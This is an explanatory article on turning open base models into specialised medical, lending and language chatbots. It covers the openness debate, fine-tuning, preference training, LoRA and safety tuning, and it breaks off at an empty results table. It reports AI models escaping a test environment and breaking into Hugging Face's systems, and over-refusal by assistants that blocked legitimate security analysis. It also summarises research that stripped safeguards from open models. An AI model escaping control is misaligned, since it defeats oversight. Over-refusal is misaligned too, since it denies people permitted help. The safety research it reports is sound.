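# Building safer, fairer and specialised chatbots on open base models

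## Open base models and the case for building on them

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. It is open if its developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it and train it further. Companies, hospitals, universities and individual programmers build on open models to make chatbots for medicine, lending, therapy, customer support and languages that the big commercial assistants handle poorly. Many of them describe their chatbots as safer or fairer than general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Critics reply that a company that publishes weights gives up its means of catching misuse and repairing faults.

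### Pretraining, and what a base model does with a question

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, and usually the most expensive. The developer gathers a large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to numerical dials, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The usual penalty for a single prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true or kind.

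Suppose someone types "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" A base model continues the text with something likely to follow it. This may be two more questions, as if the line came from a clinic's list of common queries, or a casual forum post from someone who took ibuprofen without harm. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to decline harmful requests. It will more likely reply that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that treat it, ask which tablets the person takes, and suggest asking a pharmacist. The base model may encode the same pharmacology, but it has not been trained to treat the line as a question that somebody wants answered.

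A specialised model is a base or instruction-tuned model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for one domain, task, language or group of users. Research papers often use "base model" for whatever model the developer started from, even if it was already instruction-tuned. This matters for safety claims because fine-tuning can damage an instruction-tuned model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, while a true base model refuses few requests until it is trained to.

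Several current model families still include base versions. Google DeepMind publishes the Gemma 4 family, which includes *Gemma 4 31B*, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned forms and in five sizes, the smallest meant for phones and laptops. Mistral, the French developer, lists the base version of its Large 3 model, from December 2025, as active. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends its Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base for fine-tuning and research and "not direct interaction". That model is already slightly adapted for chat, because the team trained the special markers that separate speakers' turns to make later fine-tuning with its chat format more efficient.

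### Open weights and open source

Anyone can download the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. However, European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) records no information about the data behind either version, no training code and no technical paper, so the model is open-weight but well short of open source. By contrast, The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, described Olmo, from the American institute Ai2, in late 2025 as fully open to date. Licences also vary. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a condition that the Chinese company Moonshot attached to its earlier Kimi K2, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

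James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026) that weights alone amount to "open distribution". He says openness also requires the code, the tooling and the training data, or at least a thorough and auditable account of the data. A developer who wants to build a fairer chatbot can use the weights to measure whether a model describes one group less accurately than another. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers have to compare biases in the model with biases in its data to learn how the bias got there, and most open-weight developers do not release the data. Test scores are also harder to trust without the data, because outsiders cannot check whether the test questions were in the training set.

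### What "safer" and "fairer" can mean

A common safety test gives a model harmful requests and measures its refusal rate, the share it declines. A medical chatbot could score perfectly on such a test and still tell a parent the wrong dose of paracetamol, so for a hospital "safer" mostly means correct behaviour in the medical domain. It can also mean less over-refusal, which is researchers' term for rejecting a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one. A therapy chatbot does this if it ends the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide, and the message it rejects is perhaps urgent. For a bank's lawyers, "safer" may mean only that customers' records never leave the bank's machines.

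A single training step can improve one of these and worsen another. The easiest way to raise a refusal rate is to make the model more cautious about everything, which increases over-refusal. Google DeepMind reports on both for Gemma 4. It says that the models produced minimal policy violations while unjustified refusals stayed low, but gives no figures. It ran these tests without an external safety filter. The categories it lists are child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. A wrong dose or a bad explanation of a loan falls outside nearly all of them, so developers of medical or lending chatbots have to test for those errors separately.

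"Fairer" also has several meanings. One is equal treatment, so that two loan applicants with the same income and debts, but names that suggest different ethnic origins, get the same answer. Another is avoiding stereotypes. A chatbot that passes the loan test might still make every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man when asked for a story about a hospital. A third is equal quality across languages. Google DeepMind pretrained Gemma 4 on more than 140 languages but advertises ready-made support for 35 or more. Speakers of the other hundred or so get a model that was trained on their language, with no promise about how well it works. A local developer could improve the model considerably for these speakers by fine-tuning it, but that might not reduce its stereotypes.

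### The reasons for building on open models

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. More people can obtain an open model, they can modify it more deeply, and they can adapt and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw the model after release and has little ability to monitor or moderate its use. Most arguments for building on open models rest on the first three properties, and most arguments against it rest on the last two.

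The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers that Nvidia and 24 other organisations issued on 24 July 2026. A week earlier, Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the best American ones. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that some in Washington had begun to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days. By 2 August the list of signatories had reached 235, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

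The letter's signatories want organisations to match "the right model to the right job", using small specialised models for routine work and keeping the largest models for the hardest problems. Their argument is mainly about cost, but a narrow scope also helps with safety. The developer of a chatbot for broadband customers can write down most of what the chatbot should do and test it, which nobody can do for a general assistant. However, fine-tuning a model on broadband questions does not delete the chemistry it learned in pretraining, so the chatbot may still have abilities outside its purpose.

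A stronger reason to build on open models is that organisations can train them on expert data without sharing it. A hospital may hold thousands of answers written by its clinicians, in records that it cannot prudently send to an outside company. It can fine-tune an open model on those records and use the model to answer patients' questions without the data leaving its premises. Kapoor and colleagues name healthcare and finance as the fields where this matters most. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reached a similar view in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, and added that an organisation in charge of its own model has more control over the model's biases. The agency also expected open weights to help communities too small to interest a large AI company. However, open developers generally lack the user feedback and conversation logs that closed developers use to improve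 their models.

Building on an open model also lets developers fit a chatbot's refusal policy to the people they serve, whereas the provider of a closed model sets one policy for everybody, with whatever exceptions it chooses to allow. Defenders of open weights can cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. The staff then got useful help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is good evidence that over-refusal can harm legitimate specialists,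 but not that the open model was safer in other respects, since it would presumably have helped an attacker too.

The letter's signatories also argue that openness improves safety because many outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Kapoor and colleagues agree that published weights make outside testing possible, but note that somebody still has to do it. The Linux Foundation, one of the signatories, acknowledges in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

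All of these reasons also apply to open instruction-tuned models. The one further advantage of a base model is that it has no refusals or habits trained in by another company, but the downstream developer must then supply every safeguard the finished chatbot needs.

### The case against

The signatories accept their opponents' main premise. They write that a developer no longer controls the weights once it has released them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The two sides disagree about how serious a drawback this is.

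The provider of a closed model can look for patterns of abuse across many conversations and close the accounts responsible. The developer of an open model cannot, by default, see any conversations. This privacy attracts hospitals, but it also attracts fraudsters. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open model might run: on the user's own machine, on a general cloud service, or on a platform that specialises in hosting models. Only the specialised platforms reliably know which model they are running, so they are the most likely partners for any joint monitoring.

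A developer who discovers that an open model is dangerous can ask download sites to remove it, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Restricting who may have the weights also works poorly, as Meta found when its first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. The developer can't update other people's copies either. If Google DeepMind found a serious flaw in Gemma 4 and published a corrected version, a clinic with a chatbot built on the old one would have to notice, download the replacement, and repeat its own fine-tuning and testing. Many small organisations would be slow to do so, and some would have lost the staff who built the chatbot. A closed provider could fix the model for all its customers at once. But closed providers also retire models on their own schedule, and a clinic that has spent months validating a chatbot may prefer a model that nobody else can change.

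Anyone who can rewrite the refusal policy of an open model can also remove its safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. A hospital has no wish to do that, so for its own patients this finding matters less than the related one that well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. Kapoor and colleagues note that similar problems arise with closed models when the provider lets customers fine-tune them.

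Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign the letter, published a reply on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and said open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

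Both sides of the debate have commercial interests. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) observed that Nvidia gains from any model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic earns its revenue by selling access to models that nobody else holds. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. The two sides argued about national competition, cyberattacks and weapons. Neither measured whether a specialised chatbot is safer or fairer to its users than a general one, which is a larger problem for anyone choosing a model for a clinic.

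On misuse, at least, the agreed question is how much harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools, after allowing for present defences and new ones that society could build. Kapoor and colleagues call this the *marginal* risk. They applied the test to seven earlier studies, on subjects from bioweapons to voice-cloning scams. Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), the project's own summary, reports that six were incomplete. The group added that this does not necessarily make their conclusions wrong.

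That assessment dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the most advanced closed models in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. A low marginal risk in 2024 is therefore weak reassurance about the models developers download now. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and proposed tiers of openness that a developer would earn by demonstrating safety.

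## How a base model becomes a specialised chatbot

Developers can turn a base model into a specialised chatbot with four main kinds of training. They can continue its pretraining on text from the chatbot's field, fine-tune it on example dialogues, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and have it generate answers that a person or a program grades. Few projects use all four. Soro, a chatbot on trial in 100 schools in Tajikistan in April 2026, had only continued pretraining and fine-tuning on dialogues. Its developers built 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions from Gemma 3, an older family of Google's open models (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde et al., *Soro*, 2026).

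### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a base model further on text from one field or language, such as hospital notes or Tajik prose, using the same next-token prediction objective as the original pretraining. The resulting model predicts such text better, but it is still a base model and tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, and there is little of it online. Liashkov and colleagues gathered 1.9 billion tokens from web pages, official documents, books and national school textbooks, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate English educational material. Training on eight Nvidia H200 chips took about 38 hours for the smaller model and 48 for the larger. They chose Gemma 3 partly because it splits a Tajik word into 2.38 tokens on average, compared with 2.80 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 2.86 for Qwen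 3. With fewer tokens per word, a lesson takes less computation to process and leaves more room in the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once.

Further training on a subject probably helps less when the original pretraining already covered it well. After continued pretraining and fine-tuning, the smaller Soro model answered 56.4% of questions in Tajik tests correctly, compared with 50.4% for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 of the same size. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes, about 150 times as much text as Soro's. The resulting model, GatorTronLlama, averaged 69.0% on medical question sets, compared with 68.5% for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, which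 had no extra medical training. Llama's pretraining data presumably already included a lot of English-language medical text. The question sets also barely test knowledge of how doctors write notes, so GatorTronLlama may have learned more than its score suggests.

GatorTronLlama was much worse at following instructions than the instruction-tuned Llama, scoring 0.22 against 0.53 on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Lyu and colleagues describe this as forgetting, although the base version of Llama they started from had little instruction-following ability to lose.

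Continued pretraining can also erode a model's general abilities. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, by Wang, Tissue and colleagues, derives a formula that predicts the loss at any point during this training. The formula accounts for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and how much the new text differs from the old. Developers can use it to choose settings that balance general and domain performance.

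### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to answer. The developer supplies example dialogues, each with a prompt *x* (the user's message and any earlier conversation) and a good answer *y*, and separates the speakers' turns with special markers. For an answer of *T* tokens the loss is

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the part of the answer before that token. Suppose a broadband chatbot should answer "Restart the router", with each word as one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 3.10. Most of it comes from "router", so the training step mainly makes that word more probable.

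The training loss usually covers only the answer, because a chatbot never has to write the user's side of the conversation. The model still receives the prompt as input, but it isn't penalised for failing to predict it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) both define the training objective this way. Suppose a hospital's examples contain patient records of 2,000 tokens and answers of 100. If the loss covered everything, about 95% of its terms would come from the records, and training would mostly teach the model to write records. The model might also learn to imitate patients' spelling mistakes and false beliefs.

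For Soro, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 40,000 Tajik training examples from textbook passages and other reference material. The answers imitate a teacher who uses plain language and often ends with a follow-up question. Native speakers checked a sample of several hundred and found few defects. Fine-tuning took 14 to 16 hours on a single H200 chip. Fine-tuning needs far less data than continued pretraining because it mostly changes how the model answers rather than adding knowledge.

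Developers who want the chatbot to refuse certain requests usually add examples of refusals at this stage. None of Soro's training stages was specifically about safety. Its developers rely on a filter that checks the chatbot's output for sexual content, self-harm, hate and harassment.

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of dialogues can damage abilities that the dialogues do not exercise, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In experiments reported in *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026), general ability fell by 3.4% to 14.5%. A common remedy is to mix general examples with the specialised ones. For a medical version of Llama 3 70B Instruct, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) used a mixture that was only 17% medical. *RAFT* (2026) lists two other families of methods. One limits how far the weights or outputs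 may move, and the other trains only some of the weights.

Ki and colleagues instead kept both the original model and the specialised one, and used software to switch between them token by token. It used the specialised model for about a third of tokens, and general ability fell by at most 0.5%. The drawback is that the developer has to run two models.

### Preference training

SFT trains the model on good answers but doesn't contrast them with bad ones. Experts also find some answers easier to judge than to write. A psychiatrist may struggle to write the ideal reply to a patient who has stopped taking lithium, but can quickly tell which of two replies is better. Preference training usually starts with a model that has been through SFT. It uses a set of prompts, each with a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, to make the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

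Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a simple method for this, known as DPO. Its loss for one pair of answers is

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln( *p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*) ) − ln( *p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*) ) ] ).

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, given the prompt, and *p*₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before preference training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer sets β, which controls how close the model should stay to the reference model. The loss is small when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, much more than that of the rejected answer.

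The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected one a third as likely, the loss falls to about 0.59. Training adjusts the model most on pairs that it ranks the wrong way round relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

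The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the chatbot gives the answers its experts preferred, and the developer has to check what it writes.

### Reinforcement learning from graded answers

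Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a grader, but no example answers. The model generates an answer *y*, the grader gives it a score *r*, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version that Rafailov and colleagues describe, training maximises the average of

*r*(*y*) − β ln( *p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*) ).

The second term penalises moving away from the reference model, because a grader is often reliable only for answers similar to those its makers tested it on. A model trained to score highly may produce odd answers that the grader overrates.

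For some questions, the grader can be a short program. A lending chatbot's calculation of a monthly repayment is either right or wrong, and a program can check thousands of such answers with little compute. To judge qualities such as the tact of a reply to a grieving customer, developers often train a separate reward model on preference pairs. Its loss is −ln σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), which is small when the preferred answer's score, *r*(*w*), is well above the rejected answer's, *r*(*l*). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome. For example, if the reward model overvalues disclaimers, the chatbot may learn to add them to every reply.

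The main practical difference is that DPO normally uses a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning grades the model's current answers as it trains. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct faults that appear only during training, but the developer has to keep generating answers and often run several models at once. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat a common form of reinforcement learning at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. This is modest evidence about today's much larger models, but a small team with a few thousand expert preferences has good reason to try DPO first.

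### LoRA

A developer can carry out any of this training by updating every weight in the model. This takes a great deal of memory, and each finished chatbot is as large as the original model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W*₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, *r*, is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so each has 65,536 weights. Training therefore changes 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original count. The product *BA* is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but it can express only a limited range of changes.

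Hu and colleagues set *B* to zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. They multiply *BA* by a constant, α/*r*, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W*₀ once and store the result, so the chatbot answers as quickly as before. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the trained addition took up 35 megabytes. An organisation could store a hundred specialised versions in about 354 gigabytes, instead of the 35 terabytes needed for full copies.

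Developers usually train less than 1% of a model's parameters this way, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Soro is an exception. Liashkov and colleagues used ranks of 128 and 64 for continued pretraining and 32 for SFT, reasoning that learning a language requires larger changes than learning a style. They also fully trained the layer that represents individual tokens, which brought the share of parameters trained during continued pretraining to 11.3% in the smaller model and 6.4% in the larger.

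A chatbot fine-tuned with LoRA computes its answers with *W*₀ + *BA*, and even a small *BA* can change them considerably, so freezing *W*₀ does not necessarily preserve the model's existing behaviour. Freezing does ensure that the developer can get the original model back by removing *BA*.

### Choosing the starting model

A base model has no refusal training, so the chatbot's developer must write examples of what it should decline, how it should decline, and which alarming-looking requests it should answer. Some organisations may want this freedom. A clinic for people who use drugs could train its chatbot to discuss safer injecting without having to undo another company's rule against the subject. An instruction-tuned model comes with its maker's policy, which may be too strict for that clinic and too lax for a primary school. However, it can already hold a general conversation, an ability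 few small teams could reproduce.

Evidence is mixed on whether instruction-tuned models outperform their base models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models beat their instruction-tuned counterparts on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, and on school maths problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a different benchmark, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned version did as well as the base model or better overall in every model family it compared.

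Few studies fine-tune both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model on the same data, and those few measure ability, not safety. The most direct comparison is in *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained both versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 medical examples. The instruction-tuned model's average on five medical tests fell from 32.2 to 31.4, while the base model's rose from 29.5 to 30.1. After fine-tuning, the base model was ahead on three of the five tests but far behind on one, which accounts for its lower average. Several scores are close to what guessing would achieve, so this experiment is weak evidence for either choice.

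Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned GatorTronLlama and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same five clinical writing tasks. Their final scores differed by less than 0.01 on every task, on a scale from 0 to 1. GatorTronLlama had been trained on 282 billion extra tokens, so this is not a pure comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. Still, the result suggests that a developer with good task data should choose a starting model mainly for reasons other than task performance, such as its refusal policy.

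A developer can also combine the two versions. Wu and colleagues fine-tune the base model, subtract its old weights from its new ones, and add the difference to the instruction-tuned model:

new instruction-tuned weights = old instruction-tuned weights + (tuned base weights − original base weights).

This works only if the two models share a structure and an origin, so that a change learned in one still applies to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of weights differ by less than 2% on the team's measure. In the medical experiment above, the transferred update raised the instruction-tuned model's average from 32.2 to 34.9, whereas direct fine-tuning had lowered it. *Enemray* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect spoken in Mauritania. It describes pretraining a base model further on Hassaniya text and adding the resulting LoRA update to the instruction-tuned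 version.

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tested transfer on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 medical exam questions. The original instruction-tuned model averaged 62.6 on three medical tests. Direct fine-tuning lowered this to 57.3, while transferring an update trained on the base model raised it to 65.1. Their method, GIFT, reached 68.8. It also trains the base model, but multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the instruction-tuned model gives that token, so the base model learns little from wording with a low probability. This filters out noise in the examples, but it might also filter out a hospital's unusual local rules, which the hospital wants the chatbot to learn.

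Transfer does not always help. On maths problems, plain transfer lowered the average of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 41.3 to 38.0, though direct fine-tuning lowered it much further, to 21.2. Ruan and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method to keep the comparison fair, but a developer fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model directly could choose a lower rate, which might do less damage.

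Another option is simply to average the weights of two models. Liashkov and colleagues blended Soro with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3, and a mix of about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma worked best. The smaller model's score on Tajik tests rose from 56.4% to 58.2%. Lyu and colleagues blended GatorTronLlama with the instruction-tuned Llama. The result reached 98% of Llama's instruction-following score and did slightly better than Llama on medical questions. Making nine such blends took 40 minutes, while fine-tuning GatorTronLlama on about 410,000 medical instructions took more than 18 hours.

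It is tempting to assume that a combined model keeps its maker's refusals, since the instruction-tuned weights are part of the sum. These experiments do not show that. They measured maths, code, knowledge, clinical writing and instruction-following, and a model can keep all of those while refusing less. (Researchers have used similar subtraction to isolate a "safety vector" that they can add back after fine-tuning.)

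Sometimes developers cannot start from a base model because it isn't available. Wu and colleagues could not apply their method to Qwen3-32B because no matching base version was available, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* notes that Microsoft has not released the base version of Phi-4 because of safety concerns.

### When a prompt or a document search is enough

Many chatbots need no fine-tuning. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, and a good instruction-tuned model will usually follow it. This is often enough to set the chatbot's tone, subject and reading level. For example, some Tajik teachers asked for answers suited to different school grades, and Soro's developers plan to use system prompts for this.

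A base model is less likely to follow such instructions, but it can continue a pattern, so developers can put several worked examples before the user's question. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* describes this as a widely used technique around the release of GPT-3. Instruction tuning can make models worse at learning from such examples. When İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) partly reversed the tuning in several model families in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, the models became better at learning from examples in the prompt and somewhat worse at following instructions.

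Retrieval is usually better than fine-tuning for facts that change or have to be exact, such as broadband tariffs or a hospital's current list of approved drugs. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If a tariff changes, staff can edit the document that day, whereas a model that learned the tariff in fine-tuning has to be trained again. Soro still made mistakes about regional geography and recent changes to institutions, and Liashkov and colleagues suggest that retrieval from a local knowledge base could substantially reduce them. Prompts and retrieval also do not change the weights, so they cannot erase an instruction-tuned model's refusal training.

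Fine-tuning is more worthwhile when the model handles the language badly or has to produce a very particular kind of text. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama, its score for summarising chest X-ray reports rose from 0.19 to 0.63, but its score for summarising hospital stays rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. These scores mostly measure overlap with the wording of the doctors' own summaries. GatorTronLlama reached 0.45 on the X-ray task after fine-tuning on eight examples, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the radiologists' house style. Putting those eight examples in the prompt might have achieved some of the same improvement, though the model would then have to process them again for every report.

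## Training safe behaviour into a specialised model

A chatbot fine-tuned only on harmless dialogues has no examples of how to handle a harmful request. Any refusals it inherits from an instruction-tuned starting model reflect another company's policy. The developer can train safer behaviour with the same methods that teach a chatbot its tone or its medical vocabulary. Getting a chatbot to refuse is fairly easy, but it is harder to stop it from refusing harmless requests.

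### From a written policy to a test

The developer starts by writing down what the chatbot should answer, what it should decline, and what it should answer with care. According to Google's guidance on tuning its Gemma models, behaviour that is safe in one application may be unsafe in another, so a general list of forbidden subjects is a poor substitute for these decisions. An online pharmacy might decide that its chatbot should state the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, refuse to help someone poison a relative, and give a user who seems suicidal a warning about overdoses and the number of a crisis line.

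*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises developers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start testing. Otherwise graders have to make up the policy while judging the chatbot's answers, and two graders may make up different policies.

Next, the developer collects harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. The borderline ones include harmless messages that look harmful, such as "How many of these tablets would be too many?" from a worried parent. They matter because, if every training prompt that mentions an overdose ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by learning to refuse any prompt containing the word "overdose".

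Each prompt then needs a good answer, which can come from experts, a stronger model, or the model about to be trained. After fine-tuning, and perhaps preference training, the developer tests the chatbot on new harmful prompts and on new harmless prompts that resemble them. Both scores must come from the same version of the chatbot, because a version that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts.

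### How much safety data a base model needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed early on that a small amount of safety data can make a model much safer. They started with three base models: Meta's LLaMA 7B and 13B, and Falcon 7B. They used LoRA to fine-tune each one on 20,000 general instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset, plus between zero and 2,000 safety examples.

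No open dataset suited the team's purpose, so they made one. They drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. The team then reviewed the replies by hand.

Without any safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, which the team describes as about 3% of the training data, made them much less harmful. Even with 2,000 safety examples, the model's scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than about 0.3 points. The other two models followed a similar pattern.

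However, the version with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts. These came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data had too few such prompts. They did not test this by training a version with more, but later work supports their guess.

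The wording of the safe answers also matters. The team tested MPT-7B-Chat, an existing chatbot whose training data included a well-known set of human preferences between answers. On the malicious instructions, its answers scored 1.65 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.22 for the LLaMA model trained with 500 safety examples. Instead of refusing, MPT-7B-Chat often replied that it did not understand and asked the user to rephrase, a common response in its training data. This is a poor response because it invites a malicious user to try again and confuses an innocent one.

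These experiments covered only direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to find ways round the training, and did not establish whether larger models need more examples.

### Reducing misuse in an instruction-tuned model

Instruction-tuned models often need more safety training too. Oathout and colleagues at the data company Scale AI report that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, while every leading closed model stayed below 16%.

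Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) describes an attempt to make some of Nvidia's open models harder to misuse. The main experiment used Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a finished chat model with 30 billion parameters. According to Nvidia's model card, it had been trained with reinforcement learning and then quantised, which means its weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory. The results therefore show what extra training can do for a finished chat model, but provide little evidence about building safety into a base model from scratch.

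Scale AI has an interest in the outcome. It sells training data, built the benchmark, and uses the same results to advertise its post-training service in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026).

That benchmark, *FORTRESS* (2025), covers threats to national security and public safety, such as help with biological weapons, terrorist attacks and large-scale fraud. It has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. An AI judge grades the answers to the dangerous prompts against a rubric written for each one, which gives a risk score out of 100. The harmless prompts give a separate over-refusal score, and lower is better on both.

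Scale AI illustrates the difficulty with the example of a defence agency analyst who runs an open model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one for what the analyst calls a training exercise. No provider filters the exchange, so the model itself has to answer the first request and decline the second.

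Scale trained the model in two main stages. It first used supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its red team, the staff who attack models to find their weaknesses. It then used open-weight models to generate more tasks and examples of reasoning, and continued training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The second stage was meant for use with "thinking" on, a setting where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

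With thinking on, the first stage alone lowered Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without making it refuse more legitimate requests. The second stage lowered the score further, to 15.3, but raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%. Lightning's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, did not drop.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
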